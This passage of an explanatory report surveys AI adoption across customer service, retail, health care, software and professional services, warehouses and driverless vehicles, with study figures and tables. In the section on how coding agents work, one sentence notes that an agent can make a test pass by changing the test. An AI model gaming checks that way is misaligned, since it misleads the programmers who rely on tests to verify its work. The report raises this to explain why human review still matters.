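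| Algorithm detected a request beyond the AI | 44% | 19% longer | no clear change | no clear change |
| Worker chose to take over | 12% | 10% longer | 0.52 lower | no clear change |
| Algorithm detected frustration | 9% | 41% longer | 0.93 lower | 6 points higher |

The table compares these chats with similar ones that a person handled throughout. The comparisons are less reliable than the overall results because the chats were not sorted at random. In the first row, where the AI finished alone, customers gave much lower ratings but came back no more often. Wang and colleagues suggest that customers disliked how the AI communicated, not its solutions. The last row probably reflects late intervention, since the algorithm tended to bring in a worker only after the customer had become annoyed. Workers also made less effort in these chats than in others.

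The supervisors had fewer chats to answer themselves, so they paid more attention to each one, and customers' ratings of those chats rose slightly, by 0.09 points. AI has improved a lot since 2024, so a similar system would probably finish more than 35% of its chats today, though it is less certain that customers would like it better.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company used by many online shoppers, automated much of its customer service and then partly changed course. CX Dive reports that its AI assistant handled two-thirds of service chats in its first month, in early 2024. Fortune (2025) reports that in May 2025 the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that putting too much weight on cost had led to "lower quality". PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Klarna began recruiting remote customer service staff and that Siemiatkowski said customers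 should always be able to reach a human.

Klarna was mainly changing who did the work that AI had not taken over. It said that the chatbot still handled two-thirds of enquiries and that repeat problems had fallen by 25% since the chatbot's launch. The company hoped that the new recruits would eventually replace a few thousand outsourced workers.

### Why so few shops use AI

Large retailers adopted AI early. In McKinsey's 2019 survey, 60% of retail respondents said their companies used it, up from 25% a year earlier, the largest rise of any sector. Some of that rise may come from a change in who answered the survey. But the U.S. Census Bureau found that about 14% of American retail firms used AI in May 2026, well below the national rate.

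Most retailers are small, and a small shop has too few records to train a model of its own. A chain with 500 supermarkets collects 182,500 daily sales figures a year for one brand of yoghurt, including 500 from Christmas Eve, while an independent grocer collects 365, including one from Christmas Eve.

Firm size alone can't explain why retail's AI use is below the national average, because most firms in other industries are small too. A general language model can help a small software company with its core work, but a grocer who wants to forecast demand needs sales data. Another reason may be that small shops, like building firms, have little office work for a chatbot to do.

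Bought-in tools could solve the data problem, because a company that supplies till software to thousands of shops can train one forecasting model on all their sales, then adjust it to each shop. The Census figures show little sign of rapid change so far. Between December 2025 and May 2026, AI use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. About 17% of retailers expected to be using AI within six months. But the survey may miss AI built into till software, because shopkeepers may not know it is there.

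## Health care: reading images and writing notes

Unlike small shops, hospitals have both large archives of records and a lot of office work, so they could start using AI with either. Reading scans is part of a hospital's core work, much of which is diagnosis. Writing up consultations is clerical, although the next doctor may rely on the notes.

Health organisations used AI to read scans before they used it to write notes. In McKinsey's 2022 survey, those that used AI were far more likely to report using computer vision than speech recognition or text generation, which note-writing software combines. Language models have improved greatly since then, and note-writing software has probably spread faster than imaging AI.

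### Screening for breast cancer

In many screening programmes, two radiologists independently examine every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of Germany's programme, points out that radiologists read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no cancer, and that there are too few radiologists.

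AI can reduce the number of scans that need a second reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish trial of this approach. The software gave each mammogram a risk score. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, scans with low or intermediate scores went to one radiologist and those with high scores went to two. The software also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas, but the radiologists decided whether to call a woman back for more tests.

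If 10 scans in every 100 go to two radiologists and 90 go to one, that makes 110 readings instead of 200, a cut of 45%. The trial's interim results showed a similar cut of 44% in screen-reading work, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to the usual two radiologists without it.

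| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The higher detection rate was statistically significant, but the 12% fall in cancers found between screenings was not. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. That range was enough to show that AI did not make this outcome more than 20% worse, which was the trial's main aim.

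The first and third rows also measure different benefits. Together they imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with AI, 76 more than the 262 they found without it. But only about 11 fewer cancers turned up between screenings with AI. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have caused symptoms years later, so finding them early may have helped. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Only longer follow-up can show how many of each there were.

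A radiologist still looked at every scan in the Swedish trial. The radiologist who signs a report is generally responsible for a missed cancer, whether or not software helped, though the patient may also have a claim against the hospital or the software's maker. This may be starting to change. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) reports that in September the company Vara received European certification for software that can report on normal mammograms without a radiologist's review. If the software missed a cancer, the patient's claim would probably be against the clinic or Vara.

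### Why most authorised devices are for radiology

In the United States, software that interprets scans usually needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) counts 1,430 authorisations of AI devices up to the end of 2025 and groups them by the FDA panel responsible for each.

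| Specialty | Authorisations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 1,094 | 76.5% |
| Cardiovascular | 136 | 9.5% |
| Neurology | 65 | 4.5% |
| Anaesthesiology | 26 | 1.8% |
| Gastroenterology and urology | 24 | 1.7% |
| Haematology | 20 | 1.4% |
| Ophthalmology | 10 | 0.7% |
| Pathology | 9 | 0.6% |
| Nine other panels | 46 | 3.2% |

Psychiatry had no FDA-approved AI devices, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. In September, Mesko (2026) reported in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* that the total number of approved devices had since passed 1,600.

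Radiology had data suitable for AI long before other specialties did. In the 1980s and 1990s, its equipment makers adopted DICOM, a standard file format for medical images, so software can read scans from different machines. Scans usually come with a radiologist's written findings, and sometimes a later biopsy shows whether those findings were right. Developers can use these records to label the images. Radiologists' questions are also often narrow, such as whether a scan shows bleeding in the brain.

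Pathology offers a small test of this explanation, because pathologists traditionally examined tissue on glass slides, which software cannot read. Lee and Youn link the recent growth in pathology devices to hospitals digitising these slides, but that growth was only from one authorisation in 2020–22 to six in 2023–25. Radiology's share fell from 85.5% to 77.5% between the same periods.

Suppliers are part of the explanation, along with data. Large, established companies received 93% of their authorisations in radiology, compared with 72% for start-ups. A company that already sells scanners can add AI to them and sell it through the same staff to the same customers.

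These counts are a poor measure of how much hospitals use the devices. The FDA's list includes updated versions of the same product, and some radiology entries are general software for processing or managing images. Authorisation also doesn't require proof that patients live longer or recover faster. About 96% of the devices went through a process called 510(k), in which the maker usually shows that a device is equivalent to one already on the market. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found registered prospective trials for only 34 of the devices authorised by early December 2025. Three devices had studies of outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions.

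### Drafting the doctor's note

Note-writing software, often called an AI scribe, works in five steps:

1. An app records the consultation, normally with the patient's consent.
2. Speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript.
3. A language model rewrites the transcript as a medical note, with sections for symptoms, findings and treatment.
4. The doctor compares the draft with what happened and corrects it.
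5. The doctor signs the note, which becomes part of the patient's record.

*Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* describes an AI scribe, built at Singapore General Hospital, that can handle conversations mixing several languages. A scribe's draft note can leave out a symptom or include one the patient never mentioned. The doctor who signs the note takes responsibility for such errors. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, a study of 14 emergency departments, counts reviewing, editing and signing drafts as a new duty that partly offsets the benefits.

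Two randomised trials give a fairly consistent picture of those benefits. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) assigned 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles to one of two AI scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or to no scribe. Over two months, Nabla reduced note-writing time by 9.5% compared with no scribe, while DAX had no clear effect. With Nabla, the average time per note fell from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, according to 24x7. That 15% drop is larger than the 9.5% difference between the groups, so physicians without a scribe probably got faster too.

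The other trial took place at UW Health, a hospital system in Wisconsin, where 66 clinicians received a scribe at different times over 24 weeks. *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (Rethinking Clinical Trials, 2026) reports that burnout scores fell by 20% and that clinicians spent 21 fewer minutes a day on notes. They also appeared to work 30 fewer minutes outside normal hours. But *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports that this last saving shrank to about 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant when the most extreme 3% of readings were excluded. The saving on notes held up in a similar check.

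The effects on burnout are harder to interpret. In Los Angeles, DAX users reported less exhaustion even though they did not clearly save time. Looking at the patient instead of a keyboard may be a relief, as clinicians in Wisconsin said in interviews. But participants in both trials knew whether they had the software, and those in Wisconsin had to be willing to use it, so some of the improvement may reflect their expectations. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review that pooled studies of these tools, rated the evidence for time savings as low-certainty and found that the effect on burnout could differ widely between settings.

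A larger, non-randomised study that followed clinicians in five American health systems for more than two years found similar time savings (Mass General Brigham, *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time*). Pennic (2026) gives the saving as 16 minutes of documentation for every eight hours of scheduled appointments. At that rate, a clinician with 40 hours of appointments would save 80 minutes a week. Scribe users also saw about half a patient more per week, but half a visit usually takes far less than 80 minutes, so most of the benefit seems to have gone to clinicians rather than to additional patients.

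Scribes may also affect what hospitals earn per visit, because American hospitals send insurers a code for each diagnosis. In the Wisconsin trial, professional coders scored how well the billing codes matched the notes. Notes drafted with AI averaged 6.9 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for notes that clinicians wrote themselves. With better matches, insurers might reject fewer claims, and they might pay more where a clinician would otherwise have forgotten to record a condition.

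Human scribes still save doctors more time than AI scribes do. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a pilot in which doctors treating adults spent 4.3 minutes per patient in the notes section with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one. A human scribe does some of the correcting that an AI scribe leaves to the doctor. But human scribes are expensive. At UW Health, the number of clinicians using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35 after AI scribes were introduced, and spending on human scribes fell by $4.4 million, or about $20,000 for each clinician who stopped using them.

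### Why scribes spread faster

The two applications can be compared only roughly, because the figures on imaging are mostly counts of products and those on scribes are counts of users. Still, AI devices have been on the American market since 1995, while scribes based on language models are only a few years old. By January 2026, UW Health had expanded from 66 trial participants to 556 users, who relied on the scribe for 64% of suitable notes. In the five-system study, about a fifth of the 8,581 clinicians had adopted a scribe.

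Clinicians who have access to a scribe do not always use it regularly. The physicians in Los Angeles used their scribes in only about 30% of visits. In one emergency department, clinicians used a scribe for 11% of eligible patients, and the most frequent 10% of users accounted for 70% of that use.

A lack of capability does not seem to be holding back the use of AI in diagnosis. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study published in *Science* in October 2026, in which the company's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. These results show what the system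 can do in a simulation, but not how many hospitals use such systems or whether their patients would do better.

The availability of data doesn't explain the difference either. It helps explain why radiology has much more AI than psychiatry, but radiology had digital images and recorded diagnoses decades before AI scribes existed. Scribes need less of a hospital's own data, because their makers can build them on general speech-recognition and language models.

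Regulation probably explains part of it. Software that only drafts notes generally falls outside the FDA's device rules, so its makers can sell and update it more freely. In September 2026 the FDA refused a request to exempt some radiology AI from review before sale, so makers may need new clearance for changes that affect a product's safety or performance (康, 2026, *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批*). But radiology AI already had more than a thousand authorisations, so the rules have evidently not kept it off the market.

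The two applications are also starting to overlap. Aidoc's First Read drafts reports, as a scribe does, but it has to interpret a chest X-ray first. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026), the FDA gave it a designation meant to speed up review, which is not permission to sell it. In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how it should regulate medical devices that use generative AI.

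Payment and the effort of checking the AI's work seem to matter more. American insurers usually pay the same for a scan whether or not AI helped read it, with a few exceptions, so a hospital has to recover the cost of the AI another way, such as by saving radiologists' time. An AI scribe can pay for itself by replacing a human scribe or improving billing, and some hospitals may consider less burnout worth the price.

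Checking a scribe's draft is fairly quick because the doctor was in the room and remembers the conversation. A radiologist who checks an AI's reading of a scan has to examine the scan, which is the job the AI was supposed to help with. The Swedish programme saved time by dropping most second readings. American radiologists usually read a mammogram only once, so AI will save them much less work unless regulators let it clear normal scans on its own, as Vara's European certification now does. AI may still help them find more cancers.

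## Software and professional services: language models in the main work

Software companies and law firms sell written work, which is probably the main reason information and professional services rank near the top of recent surveys of AI adoption. A hospital that buys an AI scribe, by contrast, is automating its paperwork. Software companies have gone furthest in using language models, partly because computers can do much of the checking of code.

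### How a coding agent works

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it open files, change them and run programs. Suppose an online shop charges some customers twice for delivery, and a programmer asks an agent to fix the fault. The agent typically goes through four steps:

1. It searches the repository, which holds the program's code and every earlier version, for the part that calculates delivery charges.
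2. It edits that part. It may also write a new test, such as one that places an order with a voucher and confirms that delivery appears on the bill once.
3. It runs the new test and the existing ones. If any fail, it reads the error messages and returns to the second step.
4. It submits the change for review. A programmer reads it, then either merges it into the main version or sends it back.

A test is a short program that runs some of the code and compares the result with the correct answer. Large projects often have thousands, which programmers wrote to catch their own mistakes, and running them costs very little. Tests make even an unreliable model useful because they can reject its wrong attempts. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of being right, and the tests catch every mistake, the chance of success within five attempts is 83%. Without tests, a person would have to check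 each attempt. Real attempts are less independent, because a model that misunderstands the problem may repeat the same mistake.

Tests also cover only what somebody thought of testing. Code that passes may be slow, insecure or hard to maintain, and an agent can make a test pass by changing the test. The programmer's review in the last step therefore still matters.

### Work that takes an expert to check

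Lawyers can't test a contract the way programmers run code, to see whether it protects the client. Software can confirm that a case cited in a legal argument exists, but a lawyer has to judge whether it supports the argument. Accounting software can confirm that a balance sheet balances, but an accountant may have to read the contract to decide which year a payment belongs to. A consultant's advice to enter a new market may take years to prove right or wrong.

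*Working with AI* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, is based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Anthropic's model, Claude. One chief investment officer found that an AI-generated financial forecast rested on outdated assumptions, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese article about the study. Such a forecast can be wrong even if its arithmetic is right. Huxiu also reports that law firms had junior and senior lawyers review AI drafts together so that the juniors could still develop judgement. This may be good training, but it takes up two lawyers' time.

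As models improve, expensive checks become easier to justify. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects and counted how often their work was at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

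Suppose a firm would pay a professional $1,000 for a project. It tries AI first, pays an expert to check the result, and hires the professional only if the result isn't good enough. The AI attempt is worthwhile if the attempt and the check together cost less than $1,000 multiplied by the chance that the result is good enough.

| Chance that the AI succeeds | Most the firm should spend on the attempt and check | Time this buys from an expert at $300 an hour |
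|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $25 | 5 minutes |
| 21% | $210 | 42 minutes |
| 41.3% | $413 | 83 minutes |

Five minutes is too short to check most legal or financial work, but 83 minutes is often enough. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the expert never approves bad work. Freelance projects may also be easier to hand to AI than work inside a firm, because clients have to give freelancers instructions and files.

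### What businesses use Claude for

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) examined a million records of Claude's use through its API in August 2025, each containing one prompt and Claude's response. An automated system matched the records to a US government list of the tasks each occupation involves, and separately grouped them by what the customer asked for.

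Tasks typical of computer and mathematical occupations made up 44% of the records, and office and administrative tasks made up about 10%. Among groups of requests, debugging web applications accounted for roughly 6%, marketing materials for 4.7%, and processing business and recruitment data for 1.9%. Customers delegated the task with little or no collaboration in 77% of records, compared with about half of conversations in Claude's chat product.

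Later editions show a slightly higher share for software. In January, Anthropic (2026) reported that computer and mathematical tasks made up 46% of API records for November 2025. One API record in ten involved fixing software errors, and office tasks had risen to 13%. In March, Anthropic (2026) reported that the computer and mathematical share had grown by 14% since August, which would bring it to about 50% if the increase is relative. The ten most common tasks made up 33% of API use, up from 28% in August.

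These shares probably overstate how much of the useful work is software. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, splits a job into many small API calls, and the index labels each call as a separate task. Fixing one bug might produce 50 records, while summarising a contract produces one.

The index also classifies usage by task rather than industry, so a bank's programmers count under the same heading as a software company's. A company that sells a coding tool built on Claude may have customers in every industry. The figures show that businesses use Claude most often for software work, but software companies may not be its main users.

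Another reason for software's lead, Appel and colleagues suggest, is that the information an agent needs is usually in one place. An agent changing a program can read the repository, but one planning how to sell more to an important customer might need sales records, old emails and things that only the account manager knows.

Appel and colleagues base this on the length of prompts and responses. Across tasks, a 1% longer input went with a 0.38% longer output, so a task with ten times the usual input had only about 2.4 times the usual output. They treat long outputs as a rough sign of complex work, and conclude that access to information may limit such work more than the model's ability does. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak, because some tasks, such as summarising, turn long inputs into short outputs.

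Price seems to matter less. Computer and mathematical tasks cost over 50% more than sales tasks, yet customers used Claude for them far more often. Among otherwise similar tasks, customers used Claude only about 3% less for those that cost 10% more.

Coding agents are also changing how people do other kinds of writing. In June, Anthropic (2026) reported that the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 exchanges, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had only one human prompt. People who use a coding agent for articles are probably unusually comfortable delegating, so other writers might not work the same way.

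### How KPMG used its own records

KPMG's project with SAP's assistant, which drew on records of moving clients to new software, illustrates the work involved in gathering scattered information. According to Castellacci, that work lay in deciding which of three million documents were worth giving to the assistant. KPMG did not train its own model.

Castellacci calls this co-invention, meaning that a firm finds a new use for technology it did not develop. Co-invention tends to cost more when the work is complex and specific to the firm, which may be why firms are quicker to buy a general chatbot than to build a system like KPMG's.

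The reported gains are large: coding errors fell by half, and the ninety minutes saved is about 19% of an eight-hour day. But the time saving is the consultants' own estimate, and the World Economic Forum's account does not compare the project with similar ones that did not use the assistant. Some of the improvement could have come from sorting the records, which would have helped the consultants even without AI. The case is also closer to software than to most consulting, because much of the work is code that KPMG can test. Errors would be harder to count if an assistant were working from old strategy reports.

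### What large companies tell investors

In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) studied the annual reports that S&P 500 companies filed with the US financial regulator from 2016 to 2025. The S&P 500 is an index of large listed American companies. The researchers extracted paragraphs containing AI-related terms and had a language model, GPT-5-mini, score each company from 1 to 5. The examples below come from the 2024 scores.

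| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No sign of current use | Everest, an insurer, mentions AI only in connection with new regulation |
| 2 | Exploring AI or preparing for it | Best Buy trains employees in AI |
| 3 | AI in particular products or processes, without emphasis on financial results | Fiserv, a payments company, uses AI in customer service and against fraud |
| 4 | AI in production, with expected savings or revenue | FedEx expects greater efficiency and is testing robots that sort packages |
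| 5 | AI central to strategy and financial performance | Meta uses AI to rank content, sell advertising and develop products |

In 2025, 11% of companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4, up from a combined 5% in 2022. Software companies were well ahead.

| Sector, 2025 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and services | 23% | 7% | 70% |
| Technology hardware | 24% | 24% | 43% |
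| Semiconductors | 30% | 10% | 40% |
| Telecoms | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| Commercial and professional services | 43% | 21% | 14% |
| Health care equipment and services | 51% | 26% | 6% |
| Banks | 85% | 8% | 0% |

A software company may score high because it sells AI, rather than because its programmers use it. The figures for professional services are even less informative. Most law firms and the largest accounting firms are partnerships without listed shares, so they are not in the index. The sector appears from its percentages to contain only about 14 companies, and it includes businesses such as waste collection.

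Annual reports are also a doubtful guide to AI use. American law forbids materially false statements in them, which discourages companies from making up uses of AI, but companies don't have to list every use. Banks have relied on predictive models in their core decisions for decades, yet no bank scored 5, probably because the top scores require a company to stress AI's importance to its strategy or finances. In the published examples, Fiserv scored lower for AI it already used than FedEx did for a passage that partly described tests.

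Yu and colleagues found that their average scores by industry had a correlation of 0.76 with the Census Bureau's adoption rates and 0.87 with 2025 data from Ramp, a payments company, on businesses' AI purchases. This is good evidence that the ranking of industries is roughly right, but it is little evidence of how accurate any one company's score is.

### Whether teams produce more

Coding agents have spread quickly. Anthropic reports that the share of projects with signs of agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, has more than doubled since late 2025. It is harder to find out how much more programmers and their colleagues produce as a result.

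Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that the company was producing more code per person, closing more sales per salesperson and processing more contracts. Individual employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools, so better hiring does not explain the whole increase. But employees may have adopted the tools when they had work suited to the tools, and Anthropic has an interest in the result.

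Anthropic has reported that AI wrote more than 80% of its merged code and that its engineers' quarterly code output had grown eightfold in two years, according to Live in the Future's *Claude Writes 80% of Anthropic's Code*. This need not mean eight times as much useful software, since an agent may write 400 lines where a programmer would have written 100.

Even if the extra code is just as useful, other work can limit how much a team speeds up. Suppose a team spends 60 of every 100 hours coding and the rest deciding what to build and reviewing the results. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, the same work takes 47.5 hours, so the team's output roughly doubles.

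Anthropic seems to have this problem. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees there would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in the company's Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person, and that the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier.

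Across the S&P 500, Yu and colleagues found no significant link between AI scores and revenue per employee, but they did find one with profit. Outside the technology sector, companies' profit margins were 2.7 percentage points lower when they scored 3 than when they scored 1, but 12.6 points higher when they scored 5. This resembles the J-curve in manufacturing, though very few companies outside technology scored 5, and profitable companies can more easily afford AI.

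The lack of a link with revenue does not rule out gains in output. Most high scores are recent, and revenue also depends on prices. A law firm that bills by the hour could handle twice as many cases per lawyer and earn no more, because each case would take half as many hours. Clients may also do more of the work themselves. Huxiu reports that nine of the 58 companies in Anthropic's interviews had reduced outsourcing, including software development and legal work. Some of the gains from AI in these industries may therefore go to customers.

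## Transport and construction: physical work in changing surroundings

Hauliers and builders earn their money by moving and assembling things, which a language model cannot do. Fewer than 10% of American firms in either transport or construction were using AI in early 2026. data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe* reports that firms in the EU's low-adoption industries, including these two, typically use only one type of AI, if any.

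Automating the work of drivers, warehouse staff and bricklayers could save a lot of money, because their labour is expensive, but the machines have to cope with their surroundings. This is easier in a warehouse, which a company can design around its robots, than on roads, which a haulier cannot redesign, or on a building site, which changes every day.

Surveys also miss some of the largest users of robots. Amazon uses a million robots, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Puts a Million Robots Behind Its AI Ambitions* (2026). But Amazon runs shops and data centres as well as warehouses, so the Census Bureau's industry figures leave it out.

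### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could do well at board games and intelligence tests but could not see and move as well as a one-year-old. The observation that perception and movement can be harder for machines than reasoning is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that animals have been evolving these abilities for hundreds of millions of years, so people use them without noticing how hard they are. A lack of data may also contribute, since developers could collect huge amounts of text from the internet but had no similar archive of how much force it takes to push a soft toy into a full shelf.

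Recent results fit the paradox only partly. In Microsoft's simulated medical cases, AI did much better than physicians, while an Amazon robot still failed about one in seven times it tried to put an item on a shelf. But driving is mostly perception and movement, and driverless taxis now give more than a million rides a month in California. One important difference is that a car has to avoid touching things, while a robot that packs or builds has to push against objects that bend, slide and break.

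### Warehouses

Amazon's oldest and most widespread robots avoid most of this difficulty. According to btw.media, they drive under a shelving unit, lift it and carry it to a worker, who still has to identify, grasp and scan each item. The robots follow a grid of markers on the floor, so they need to recognise very little.

Robot arms that move packed parcels have a harder job, though parcels have fairly regular shapes. In *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction*, Li, Keipour and colleagues (2025) tested a model that adjusts where an arm grips a parcel and which suction cups it uses. Over more than 2 million picks at Amazon test stations, the model reduced failures by 20% compared with a simpler method.

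Loose items are harder still, because one warehouse can hold more than a million different products. Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025), in *Stow*, describe an Amazon robot that puts items into fabric shelves, a task that workers do more than 14 billion times a year. It works in four steps:

1. A worker checks each item, sets aside those the robot can't handle, such as liquids, and puts the rest on a conveyor.
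2. Cameras photograph the shelves, and models estimate how much room each compartment has behind the elastic bands that hold its contents in.
3. Software chooses an item, a compartment and a movement that should work quickly.
4. One machine pulls the bands aside. The robot arm then pushes the existing contents over with a metal plank, if necessary, and feeds the item in, using force sensors to feel for obstructions.

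Hudson and colleagues analysed 100,000 attempts in a working warehouse.

| Outcome | Share of attempts | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Item stored correctly | 85.9% | none |
| Item not stored, but still in the robot's grip | 9.3% | lost time |
| Item fell to the floor | 3.8% | a person has to deal with it |
| Other fault, such as an item sticking out | 0.8% | possible trouble later |
| Item damaged | 0.2% | lost stock |

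The robot succeeded in 91% of attempts when it could use free space but only 67% when it had to push other items aside, which supports the idea that contact is the main difficulty.

The robots stored 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. Since one worker feeds three robots, together they store about 672 items for each hour of the worker's time. But at these error rates, the three robots would cause about 38 drops, breakages and other faults an hour. If each fault took a person about three minutes to fix, the robots would save no labour, even before counting maintenance. Reducing faults therefore matters more than increasing speed, as Hudson and colleagues also conclude.

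Some faults are also easier to prevent than others. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025) used about 17,000 attempts to test a new way of choosing how to grip items. The results suggested that the method could reduce dropped items by 41% but pickups of several items at once by only 2%. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes a bag-packing robot that also picked up several bags at once, and sometimes left one sticking out of its box.

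Amazon has been slower to introduce robots that handle loose items than ones that carry shelves. Fortune (2025) reported in November that Vulcan, an Amazon robot with a sense of touch, could do much of the work in two of the most common warehouse jobs, but that its use was still limited. Amazon announced Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated arms, in October 2025 and had stopped using it by February 2026, though it said it would keep using the underlying technology, according to an update to Greenawalt's *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (2025). In June it unveiled a mobile robot that responds to conversational prompts (BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push*, 2026), which makes the robot easier to direct but doesn't improve its ability to grip items.

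### Public roads

A driverless car has to recognise vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians and roadworks, predict what the people around it will do, and keep adjusting its path, and a mistake can kill someone. Although the operator can't control other road users, it can choose where the car drives, and the car can usually slow down or stop when the situation is unclear.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has expanded quickly under these conditions. By September 2026, it served 14 American cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). Bloomberg's estimates of its fleets add up to at least 3,600 cars, including more than 1,200 in San Francisco and 900 in Los Angeles (cited in Herger, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, 2026). The cars cover about 50 million miles a quarter (El Español, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*, 2026).

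The most detailed figures come from California's regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1.53 million rides in September, 50% more than a year earlier. The quarterly figures below are more mixed, and some of the April–June values are calculated from the changes Hubbard gives.

| Waymo in California, 2026 | April–June | July–September |
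|---|---|---|
| Rides | 4.2 million | 4.1 million |
| Miles driven | 28 million | 33 million |
| Share of miles without a passenger | 41% | 48% |
| Remote help per 1,000 miles | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Collisions per million miles | 10.3 | 6.0 |

Waymo's cars have no drivers to pay, but they still wear out and use electricity when driving empty. They also need remote staff, who helped a car about once every 200 miles, whether or not it had a passenger. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was using cars to prepare for new areas. In late October, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

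The fall in collisions is too large to be chance, but some of it may be due to where the cars were driving. Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months and returned to them gradually from the end of July. The regulator also counts any contact, however minor, so these rates can't be compared with police records of crashes by human drivers.

Driverless trucks are much further behind. Paxton (2026) points out in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* that the industry has seemed close to success for years, even though following a known route along a highway looks easy to automate. Trucks have less room for error than taxis. A loaded truck at highway speed can need more than 150 metres to stop, so it has to recognise hazards from further away, and it can't safely stop in a fast lane to wait for help.

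Aurora, an American developer of driverless trucks, had driven 440,000 miles by June 2026. Waymo drives that far in California in little more than a day. Aurora lost $270 million in the second quarter on revenue of $2 million, according to 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026). It plans to have 200 driverless trucks on the road by the end of the year, and the freight company Hirschbach intends to add 500 to its fleet in 2027 and 2028. Aurora's manufacturing partner Roush aims to be producing trucks at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026 (FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*, 2026). One competitor, Volvo, launched a service in Texas with partners this autumn (FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes*, 2026).

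Hauliers might want Aurora's driverless trucks because they could run for more of the day. The company expects 200 of them to bring in about $80 million a year, or $400,000 each. At its target price of just over $2 a mile, each truck would have to cover nearly 200,000 miles a year, roughly twice what a long-haul driver usually manages. American rules generally allow a driver 11 hours at the wheel before a ten-hour break, so much of the extra mileage would come from running the trucks during those breaks.

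### Routes, schedules and delivery notes

Transport firms can use AI without robots. A van with 15 deliveries can make them in more than a trillion orders, and routing software finds a short route without trying them all. Such software is decades old and does not have to use machine learning. Predictive AI improves the time estimates used to plan the route. If the software allows ten minutes for every stop, but stops at blocks of flats take 15, a van with five such stops will finish 25 minutes late. A model trained on past deliveries can allow for the difference, using data that the van's satellite tracker and the driver's scanner already record.

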